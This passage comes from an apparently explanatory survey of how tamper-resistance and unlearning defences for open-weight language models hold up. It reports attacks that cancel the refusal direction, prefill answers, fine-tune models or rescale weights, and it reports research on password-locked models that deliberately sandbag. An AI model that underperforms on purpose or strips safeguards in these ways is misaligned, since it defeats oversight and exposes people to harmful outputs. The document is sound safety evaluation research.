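as low as possible, so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ to lower the harmful loss moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$. The loss on ordinary text then changes by about $-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$. This is positive when the gradients oppose each other, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

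SEAM avoids the large loss of capability that TAR causes before any attack. In its developers' tests, the MMLU score fell only from 45.8% to 45.0%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied SEAM and TAR to several models and then attacked those models without further training, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. One attack cancelled the activation pattern associated with refusal, and the other supplied the opening of a compliant answer. Both need access to the weights or to the software that runs the model, but they use much less computing power than fine-tuning.

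Supplying an opening had a small effect on the models with 8 billion weights, while cancelling the refusal pattern had a very large one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SEAM, cancelling the pattern raised the ASR from 2% to 73% on the BeaverTails benchmark, from 0% to 96% on AdvBench and from 1% to 93% on HarmBench. The model with no added defence reached 97% on AdvBench, practically the same as with SEAM.

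SEAM's protection depends on the attacker following the gradient of the harmful loss, which this attack doesn't do, so it never triggers the damage. A single version of the edit, applied to every input, lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%. The attacker therefore got a model that complied and still worked. The edit is also too simple to have supplied the harmful information, so that information must have been in the weights throughout.

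TAR held up better. Its ASR rose from 5% to 26% on BeaverTails, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the other two benchmarks. In the main comparison, the ASR rose from 4% to 62% on AdvBench and from 29% to 33% on HarmBench, while a later table gives 68% and 77% for what appear to be the same attacks.

These rates also depend on a generous way of counting, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. So they repeated the test with fewer versions, chosen because they had done well on other requests. With one version, the ASR for SEAM was still 84% on AdvBench and 58% on BeaverTails, though just 8% on HarmBench. With ten, it was at least 70% on all three. TAR's rate on BeaverTails with one version was 6%, hardly more than with no attack, so most of its rise to 26% came from trying many versions. The case against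 SEAM is therefore much stronger than the case against TAR.

Kuo and colleagues also built their own defence, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which simulates the cancelling of refusals during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. They compared it with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under both kinds of attack. One of these defences, Vaccine, trains the model to keep its refusals when its activations are disturbed. The table gives the ASR on BeaverTails in percent.

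| Defence | After fine-tuning | After cancelling refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67 |

Of the single defences, TAR does best after fine-tuning and ART does best after the other attack. In each case, the best defence is the one whose training simulated that attack. ART gives no protection against fine-tuning. Combining TAR and ART keeps most of both benefits, as expected if each blocks a separate way of reaching the same ability, but the combined model still complied with 43% and 67% of requests.

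TAR's 83% in this table is far above the 26% in the main comparison, although the benchmark and the base model are the same. The gap presumably arose because the researchers trained or attacked the two TAR models differently, so neither number may hold for TAR in general.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same pattern with other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its original training, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks that required no training substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. Some of these attacks used the system prompt and the start of the answer, and others used the activations. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

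### Whether the tests form one order

The refusal results of Tamirisa and colleagues show that removal tests can't all be ranked in a single order from easy to hard, because passing the prompt test doesn't imply passing the fine-tuning test, or the reverse. Suppose a model passes the prompt test if its ASR is below 20%, and the fine-tuning test if its ASR after fine-tuning is below 70%. RR then passes the prompt test with 1.4% but fails the fine-tuning test with 84.8%, while TAR fails the prompt test with 31.4% but passes the fine-tuning test with 63.9%.

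Fine-tuning and training-free tampering can't be ranked by difficulty either. If the pass marks in Kuo and colleagues' tests are 60% after fine-tuning and 70% after cancelling refusals, TAR passes only the fine-tuning test and ART passes only the refusal-cancelling test.

The pass marks are arbitrary, but the problem doesn't depend on them. Whenever two tests rank two defences in opposite orders, someone can choose pass marks that let each defence pass only one test. The reversals in these studies are also too large to be noise. TAR trailed RR by 30 points before fine-tuning and led it by 21 points afterwards.

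Attacks can still be ranked when the kind of access and the method of scoring stay the same, because a longer search, more attempts or better settings can only raise the worst result that a tester finds. The full-strength attack on Booster is therefore a harder test than the weak one, and the best of 40 trials is a harder test than any single trial. Across kinds of access, a firm ranking exists only where one kind of attack contains another, and even then a real attack can fall far short of that ranking, as the mild results of the embedding-space attack in *TAMPERBENCH* show.

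The lack of a single ranking matters most when comparing how well defences resist attack. Judging whether a method has removed the knowledge is simpler, because one recovery from the model's own weights shows that it has not. In the benchmark of Che and colleagues, for every method that left the model able to write fluently, the model's accuracy was at least 0.57 after the most effective attack, more than twice what guessing would give.

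## Circuit-broken models whose hidden ability is known

In the cases so far, testers had to infer from attacks whether a model still had an ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. A password-locked model performs well on a task only when the prompt contains a certain password. The password contains no information about the task, so if the model does well with it, the ability must be in the weights, and any test result indicating removal is wrong.

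In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when a password was present and a much weaker one when it was absent. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of it. Recovery on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are harder to memorise and give the model more to learn from than a choice among four letters, which conveys at most two bits of information.

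### Adding a circuit breaker to the lock

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to make password-locked models harder to unlock. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built their own version for *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They first trained an ordinary password lock, then applied representation rerouting (RR), treating prompts without the password as the harmful text to disrupt and prompts with it as the text to preserve. They had to tune the weight on the disruption for each model. If it was too large, the model lost its ability even with the password, and if it was too small, the lock gained no extra protection.

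*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises Hofstätter and colleagues' findings. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability, but activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning for finding hidden abilities.

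### An edit that opens one lock and not the other

Le and colleagues suspected that steering had failed because it used the wrong kind of edit. Their alternative, reference grafting, is a form of training-free tampering. They record a model's activations with and without the password and take the direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) from the average locked state to the average unlocked one. They then change each activation $h$ to

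$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v.$$

This replaces the position of $h$ along $v$ with $t^{*}$, the average position when the password is present. The edit uses the same $t^{*}$ for every question, so it can't supply the answers.

In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved the position from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low and then rose steeply about 61% of the way along, near 31. Zero is only 29% of the way along, which explains why setting the position to zero recovered only about a quarter of the hidden performance.

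Grafting at up to five layers recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on eleven models with plain locks, about as much as fine-tuning did. Le and colleagues then built a circuit-broken lock. The graft that had recovered 99% on the plain lock recovered −11% on this one. The other methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered at most 19%. An embedding-space attack with one set of vectors for all questions recovered at most 2%.

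A tester who didn't know about the password could easily have concluded that the ability was gone, and could have cited as a control the fact that fine-tuning had worked on the plain lock. That conclusion would have been false, because with the password the circuit-broken model's accuracy was within 0.04 of the base ceiling.

Le and colleagues also found that taking out the RR adapter restored the plain lock. This is weaker evidence that the ability had survived, because doing so returns the weights to their earlier values and would bring back even an ability that the adapter had destroyed.

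Grafting probably fails because RR acts at many layers. In Tan and colleagues' version, each layer in the middle half of the network pushes the activations away from their original values, so later layers can undo a correction made at an earlier one. Le and colleagues fitted a more flexible map from locked to unlocked activations. It reproduced the unlocked position along $v$ almost exactly but recovered almost none of the ability.

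Tan and colleagues restored the full ability in their circuit-broken models. They ran the password through the model, saved the intermediate results that the model normally uses when processing later tokens, and inserted these at every layer while the model answered a question without the password. They prove that this is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so full recovery is expected. More surprisingly, a wrong password in the same format worked about as well. The same proof implies that putting that wrong password in the prompt should work too. Someone might therefore restore an ability hidden behind a password by chancing on a suitable prompt, even when fine-tuning fails.

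### How a recovery percentage can be negative

Both studies measure recovery as a share of the gap between locked and unlocked performance:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after the attack} - \text{locked accuracy}}{\text{unlocked accuracy} - \text{locked accuracy}}.$$

$R$ is 0 if the attack changes nothing, 1 if it recovers everything, and negative if it leaves the model less accurate than it was when locked. Several of Tan and colleagues' circuit-broken models scored about 97% with the password and 26% without it. For such a model, a recovery of −11% would mean that accuracy fell from 26% to about 18%.

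A fall like that can happen without any loss of knowledge. Some of these locked models gave the same letter for every question, so their scores would fall if an edit made them switch to a letter that is correct less often.

A small gap can also produce extreme recovery percentages. On a second set of questions, one circuit-broken Llama-3-8B scored only 5 points higher with the password than without it. Its score dropped 12 points after grafting, so its recovery came to −240%.

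Recovery percentages for the two kinds of lock aren't directly comparable either. Tan and colleagues trained their plain locks to give wrong answers, so these models scored between 0% and 4% without the password, while circuit-broken models scored about as well as guessing. An attack that only made a model guess at random would therefore count as a recovery of about 25% on a plain lock that scores 2% when locked and 95% when unlocked, but roughly zero on a circuit-broken lock.

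Le and colleagues give 19% as the upper limit for the other methods, which is not negligible. With locked and unlocked scores of 26% and 97%, recovering 19% of the gap would mean an accuracy of about 39%, well above guessing. If fine-tuning came close to that limit, a careful tester would have seen a sign that some ability remained.

### Why fine-tuning worked in one study and failed in the other

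Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning could unlock circuit-broken models, while Le and colleagues found that it mostly couldn't. The studies used different models and questions. Le and colleagues locked Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on school science questions, whereas the models Hofstätter and colleagues released include versions of Mistral-7B tested on WMDP. Le and colleagues don't say how many examples or steps they used for fine-tuning, so the amount of fine-tuning may also have differed.

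The locks probably differed in strength too. When Le and colleagues tried grafting on the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 89% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, compared with −11% on Le and colleagues' own lock. The weight on the disruption could account for this difference, although the change of questions may have contributed. A lock that is easier to open by grafting may also be easier to open by fine-tuning.

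In a third study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues used the released Mistral models. They tested two versions of each lock, one built on the base model and one on the model trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent, not the share of the gap recovered. Guessing would score about 25%.

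| Attack | Plain lock, base | Plain lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

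Full fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken base model to 58.4%, close to the best result for that model, but brought the circuit-broken instruct model to only 29.4%, little better than guessing. The disagreement between the two earlier studies therefore also appears within this one, where the attack method was the same and only the starting model changed.

Fine-tuning also did worse on the plain locks than on the circuit-broken ones, the opposite of what Le and colleagues found. The reason may be too few training examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four correct examples in their main fine-tuning experiments on other models and may have used as few here, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Prefilling the answer did much better on the plain locks, so a tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have missed most of the ability.

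The choice of training data matters as well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team hide abilities in some models and another team try to identify those models. (Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability on a test.) Fine-tuning on one correct example of the tested task unlocked both locked models in the main game. But one of these models underperformed only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking performance. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't unlock either. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies that unlocked models by fine-tuning often used examples much closer to the test.

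Their results also show the opposite error, in which fine-tuning overstates a model's hidden ability. Fine-tuning on a single example raised the hacking model's score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Some models with no hidden ability also improved, one by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A rise in score after fine-tuning can therefore include ordinary improvement at the task.

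### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Le and colleagues measured 89% recovery on the released circuit-broken model by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once they required coherent answers. On the released plain locks, the text remained coherent after grafting.

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, the model only has to give the correct letter a higher probability than the other three at one point in the text. A written answer requires a long run of suitable tokens, and RR can disrupt the activations at each of them. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being suitable, the chance that all the tokens in a 200-token answer were suitable would be only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$.

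Because the edit contains no answers, the 89% score is good evidence that the knowledge is still in the model. The 35% score is a better guide to how much usable help an attacker would get from this edit.

Even without an attack, a free-generation test can also make a method look more successful than a multiple-choice test does. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that cut the attack success rate on open-ended harmful requests by 91.4%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the model's accuracy fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mainly made the model refuse and did not erase the facts.

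*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes multiple-choice questions as a way to detect this kind of suppression. If a model has lost a fact, it should give the options almost equal probabilities, but if the fact is only obscured, the model should still give the right one a higher probability. A clear preference for the right answers is good evidence that knowledge remains, but equal probabilities are weaker evidence that it has gone, because training can also damage the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

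*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared RMU with NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model to treat its original answers as undesirable. The two models had the same accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, but when they wrote their own answers, the RMU model gave the correct fact 16% of the time and the NPO model 2%. NPO had lowered the model's scores for all four answer letters to similar levels, and in one example the model answered an open question by repeating a meaningless string, so its 2% may partly reflect an inability to write an answer. The TAR model scored 0%, but it had also lost much of its general ability to write answers.

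Even tests that need only short answers can disagree. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested methods for making models forget particular scientific claims. Forgetting appeared stronger on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions.

### How far locked models resemble ordinary ones

Le and colleagues' circuit-broken lock shows that a model can retain nearly all of an ability even when fine-tuning restores little of it. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary harmful knowledge. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, a little fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge that RR had seemed to remove, so resistance like the lock's may be unusual.

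The training for a circuit-broken lock deliberately preserves the ability by keeping the model's activations close to their original values whenever the password is present. When developers use RR on harmful knowledge, they preserve the activations for harmless text instead. Nothing in the training protects the harmful knowledge, so some of it could be lost. A failed attack on such a model is therefore more plausibly a sign of removal than the same failure on a locked model, although it still isn't proof.

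Le and colleagues found that a direction calculated from school science questions could unlock hidden biology knowledge in plain-locked models. The direction seems to reflect whether a model is withholding its ability, whatever the subject, so the lock may not suppress biology knowledge specifically. The direction also depended on how they created the lock. Directions from models prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing from models trained to underperform. If training has instead weakened particular facts, there may be no general direction that an edit could use to recover them.

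Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may open their locks unusually easily. For most tasks, they trained the strong model on the task itself before training the locked models to imitate it, which may have made good performance easier to restore. In a small experiment with artificial number problems, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to open as locks added by fine-tuning. Harmful knowledge that a model has never used in its answers might take even more examples to bring out, so a fine-tuning budget that opens a lock may be too small for an ordinary model.

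Testers of an ordinary model have no password to check their verdict with. Taylor and colleagues faced this problem even in their own game. They needed some models that weren't hiding anything, but fine-tuning had lowered a few scores, and they couldn't reliably tell whether a model had lost an ability or was concealing it. So they required these models to score no more than five points below the originals on any task in the game.

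## Whether removing information guarantees slow recovery

Most of the unlearning methods examined so far failed their tests because the weights still held the knowledge. If a method did remove the knowledge, an attacker might need a long time to restore it. But slow recovery would be guaranteed only if testers could establish that the knowledge was gone and its absence made fine-tuning slow.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

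Deeb and Roger train a model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others, so that the training doesn't teach it the answers. Suppose a model has unlearned that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The tester trains it on the first fact and asks about the second. The first fact doesn't help the model work out the second, so if it now answers 1980, the date must still have been in its weights after unlearning. The training must have undone a general suppression of such answers that the unlearning had applied to both facts.

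Facts that are independent of each other are hard to collect. WMDP has 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, but some are duplicates or draw on the same facts, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785. They also used the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and random birthdays for invented people. In each run, they trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others.

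They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Because the original model is retrained too, improvement from general practice at the test doesn't count as recovery. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept general accuracy within 5% of its original level.

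That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing already scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would bring accuracy back to 61.6%, which restores about 81% of the original margin over guessing. Most of the information had still survived. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

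The birthdays were an exception. The model had learned them in an extra round of fine-tuning, and after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so the model recovered little of this knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to reverse. If so, tests that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then unlearn them overstate how well unlearning works.

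This result also shows how much the test depends on independent facts. An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally repeated some names with different dates, and retraining on that version did recover the information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the recovery largely disappeared for those two methods.

A low recovery rate does not prove that information was removed. If unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a milder case, in which a model withheld some people's birthdays but freely gave other people's. Retraining raised accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test still detected knowledge that was hidden this selectively. The test can't be used for skills such as programming, because training on some problems improves performance on the rest.

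### Models that never read the material

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with language models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data, so the filtered model is close to the retrained "gold standard" for unlearning.

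Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, far above chance. To measure what the filtered models knew, O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering had no visible effect on abilities unrelated to biology.

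The fine-tuning attacks were far longer than those in earlier work. Each made two passes over 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breakers. This result is better evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the harmless text can't teach biology.

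Filtering did not stop attackers who supplied the information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the model each paper's abstract, which contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breakers made the filtered models fail this open-book test, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the same test. The answer came from outside the model, so these results aren't evidence against removal, but removal is less useful when the information is easy to look up.

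Another attack optimised vectors inside the network, much as an embedding-space attack does at the input. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but had little effect when the model rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the vectors gave the model tricks for multiple-choice tests. Scores also often rose when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, which they had hoped would make the models harder to attack. A higher score after training on biology is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any biology.

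The benefits may also be limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that answering virology questions requires precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, while being rude or complying with a request does not require such facts.

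They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than compute, and point out that WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

A re-test found much faster recovery. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps that ten defended models needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology. The strongly filtered model had not reached 60% after 510 steps at one learning rate, but it took only about 126 steps when the rate was tripled. At that higher rate, models with the nine other defences, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B, took between 20 and 66 steps.

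Filtering was still the most durable of the ten, though the models differ too much for an exact ranking. The scoring probably explains part of the gap between 126 steps and 10,000. On the ordinary questions, the filtered model started at 40.8%, below the longest-answer rule's score, so an attack could raise its score considerably by teaching it to exploit the format. The learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since O'Brien and colleagues had used a rate between the two.

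### Zero information, one step

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, asked whether the absence of information could guarantee slow recovery even in principle. They measure information as mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

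$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The mutual information between $Y$ and $Z$ is then one bit if $Z$ records the result and zero if $Z$ is unrelated to the toss.

For filtering, the paper uses this measure to quantify the information that the weights carry about the particular harmful documents left out of training. For unlearning, it quantifies the information that the model's internal states or outputs carry about the right answers. A value of zero for unlearning is a stronger result than a failed probe, because it means that no decoder could use those states to do better than guessing.

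Recovery time is the number of training steps an attack $\mathcal{A}$ needs to bring the loss on the harmful task down to a threshold $\epsilon$. Starting from released weights $\theta$, and writing $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps,

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\},$$

where the average covers any randomness in the attack. A certificate would be a rule that takes the mutual information at release and returns a number of steps below which no permitted attack can succeed.

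A model with a single weight shows why no such rule can be both universal and useful. The input $X$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is $Y = X$. The model outputs $aX$, and its developer releases it with $a = 0$. It therefore outputs 0 whatever the input, which reveals nothing about $Y$, so the mutual information is zero. The squared loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

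because $X^2 = 1$. Its gradient is $a - 1$, which is −1 at the start. One step of size 1 gives

$$a_1 = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1,$$

and the loss is zero. The model has gone from knowing nothing to answering perfectly in one step.

The example also covers filtering. The developer can give the model a second weight for some useful task and train only that weight, on safe data. No harmful data has then influenced any weight, but the attack on $a$ works exactly as before and does not affect the useful task.

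Changing the model's output slightly, to $abX$, can give the opposite result. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, a single step again solves the task. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the parameters. Both versions output 0 for every input, so they contain the same information about the answer, but the first recovers in one step and the second never recovers.

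### What the proof rules out

The one-weight model shows that zero mutual information alone can't certify that recovery takes more than one step, if the certificate is meant to cover models like this one and attackers who can use this step size. It doesn't show that real language models without hazardous knowledge recover quickly. A certificate might still exist for a narrower class of models if it included assumptions about how they respond to training. Rosati and colleagues say that the result limits what information removal can certify by itself and is not an argument against filtering or unlearning.

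It is also consistent with using Deeb and Roger's criterion as a definition of removal. The attacker in the one-weight example trains on pairs of $X$ and $Y$, which contain the answers, whereas Deeb and Roger's attacker trains only on other facts. If neither the weights nor those facts carry any information about a missing answer, no calculation on them can beat guessing, however long it runs. Removing all the information from the weights therefore guarantees that the attacker must get the content from elsewhere. It does not determine how many steps the model then needs to learn that content, and a capable model may learn it very fast.

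Recovery can also be slow when all the information remains. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model whose output is a single number $\theta$, starting at 0. It trains on one harmful example, whose answer $Y$ is 1 or −1, and on several safe examples whose answer is always 0. With a step size of 0.5, the harmful example moves $\theta$ to $0.5Y$, and each later safe example halves it. If three safe examples follow, $\theta$ ends at $0.0625Y$. The output is close to 0, but its sign still determines $Y$.

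In this case, an attacker who retrains on the harmful example at the same step size needs three steps to reach a loss of 0.01. Two steps would have been enough if the harmful example had come last in training. The order of training changed the recovery time, while the information stayed at one bit. In an experiment on the small language model Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be quicker when the target material came later in training, although Rosati and colleagues did not measure the information in those models.

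### Same outputs, different response to training

An attacker can sometimes change how a model responds to training without changing its outputs. A language model's attention layers compute a "query" vector for one token and a "key" vector for another, then multiply them to determine how much the first token draws on the second. The output depends on the queries and keys only through this product, so multiplying all the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every output the same.

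Gradient descent does respond to the change. Suppose a query weight is 2 and a key weight is 3, so their product is 6. With $\alpha = 8$ they become 16 and 0.375, and the product is still 6. But changing the key weight by one unit now changes the product by 16 instead of 2. The gradient descent step in that weight is proportional to this sensitivity, so the step is 8 times as large, and each unit of it has 8 times the effect. The key weight's contribution to learning is therefore 64 times what it was, while the query weight's shrinks to 1/64.

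This matters for certificates because mutual information depends on what a model reveals, which rescaling leaves alone. Every rescaled version of a model would get the same guaranteed number of steps, so the guarantee can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest version. Write $T_g(\theta)$ for the rescaled weights and $B$ for the guaranteed number of steps. Then

$$B \;\leq\; \inf_{g}\, \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta);\mathcal{A}).$$

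Rosati and colleagues tested the idea on the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned all the weights with plain gradient descent on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, four at a time, for one pass of 293 steps. They kept another 100 for testing. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, which differed only in question order, and the median number of steps before training accuracy first reached 60%.

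| Model | $\alpha$ | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model's weights made it match the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it slower than the filtered model, even though its training data had included all the hazardous material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance once scaling is accounted for.

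The experiment shows only that slow recovery needn't mean missing information, since a rescaled model with all its knowledge can also recover slowly. Whether filtering adds resistance depends on how the filtered and unfiltered models compare under the best attack on each. By Rosati and colleagues' own argument, the comparison should be between the fastest versions of each model, but they looked for a faster version of only the filtered model and never rescaled the unfiltered one to speed it up. If rescaling had helped the unfiltered model as much, it would again have recovered faster than the filtered one.

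The unfiltered model also still scores higher on the held-out questions, with 60.0% against 54.0%. Rescaling narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, and averaging the three runs doesn't remove this error because they used the same questions. The remaining gap could therefore be real or due to chance.

It is also unclear how much knowledge of biology the scores reflect. The unrescaled filtered model's 45.3% and the slowed unfiltered model's 42.7% are both slightly below what the longest-answer rule scores on the full benchmark, and training on more than a thousand multiple-choice questions could easily teach a model such a rule. The held-out questions came from a random split of the benchmark, so some probably shared facts with the training questions. Deeb and Roger had discarded most of WMDP because of this kind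 of overlap.

The step counts are also coarse, because Rosati and colleagues measured accuracy only every 25 steps. The filtered model's original disadvantage of 150 steps to 125 is therefore a single interval, though the slowdown to 225 is much clearer. All the runs were short compared with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and they used questions with answers rather than the scientific documents used there. Rescaling also has its exact effect only under plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam adjust the step for each weight and would respond differently.

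These results come from one pair of models, and in the body of the paper Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget". O'Brien and colleagues did not consider rescaling in *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared more than a year earlier, but they warned that other tampering attacks might extract more than theirs had. A fairer comparison would look for the fastest rescaling of both models and then run a long attack using documents, scored with questions that the model can't answer from the options alone.

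### Rescaling after unlearning

Rosati and colleagues also tried rescaling on an unlearned model. They first trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories into four categories. They then made it unlearn two of the categories by training it to give those stories the same internal states as stories from the other two. Its accuracy at telling the two target categories apart fell from 91.7% to about 53%, with 50% expected from guessing. In one run, retraining the unlearned model took 280 steps. Rescaling it with $\alpha = 32$, which left its outputs unchanged, cut this to 25 steps on the same training examples.

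This model could have misled a tester into thinking the information had been removed. It took about 252 steps to recover, averaged over three runs, while a copy that had never learned the news categories took only 75 to learn the two target ones. By the usual rule, recovery slower than learning from scratch suggests removal. A probe also found no more information in the model's last layer than in an untrained network's. Yet the rescaled copy recovered in a third of the time the untaught copy needed.

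This shows that the outcome of comparing recovery times can change when the models respond differently to training. It doesn't prove that the old knowledge had survived, because nobody rescaled the untaught copy. The result comes from one run, and both versions recovered fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so a higher rate might have sped up the original version's recovery too.

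Another of their experiments shows that an attacker can change the learning rate instead of rescaling. They attached a small trainable layer to a frozen Pythia-160M and set it to output zero for every input, so its output revealed nothing about the answers. They then shrank the signal feeding that layer by a factor $s$. With the signal at full strength, the layer typically recovered after one step. With $s = 0.02$ it took about 306 steps, and with $s = 0.015$ it hadn't recovered after 500. But shrinking the signal by $s$ has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$. With $s = 0.02$, an attacker could restore one-step recovery by raising the learning rate from 0.1 to $0.1/0.02^2 = 250$.

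### Slowing the attacker through curvature

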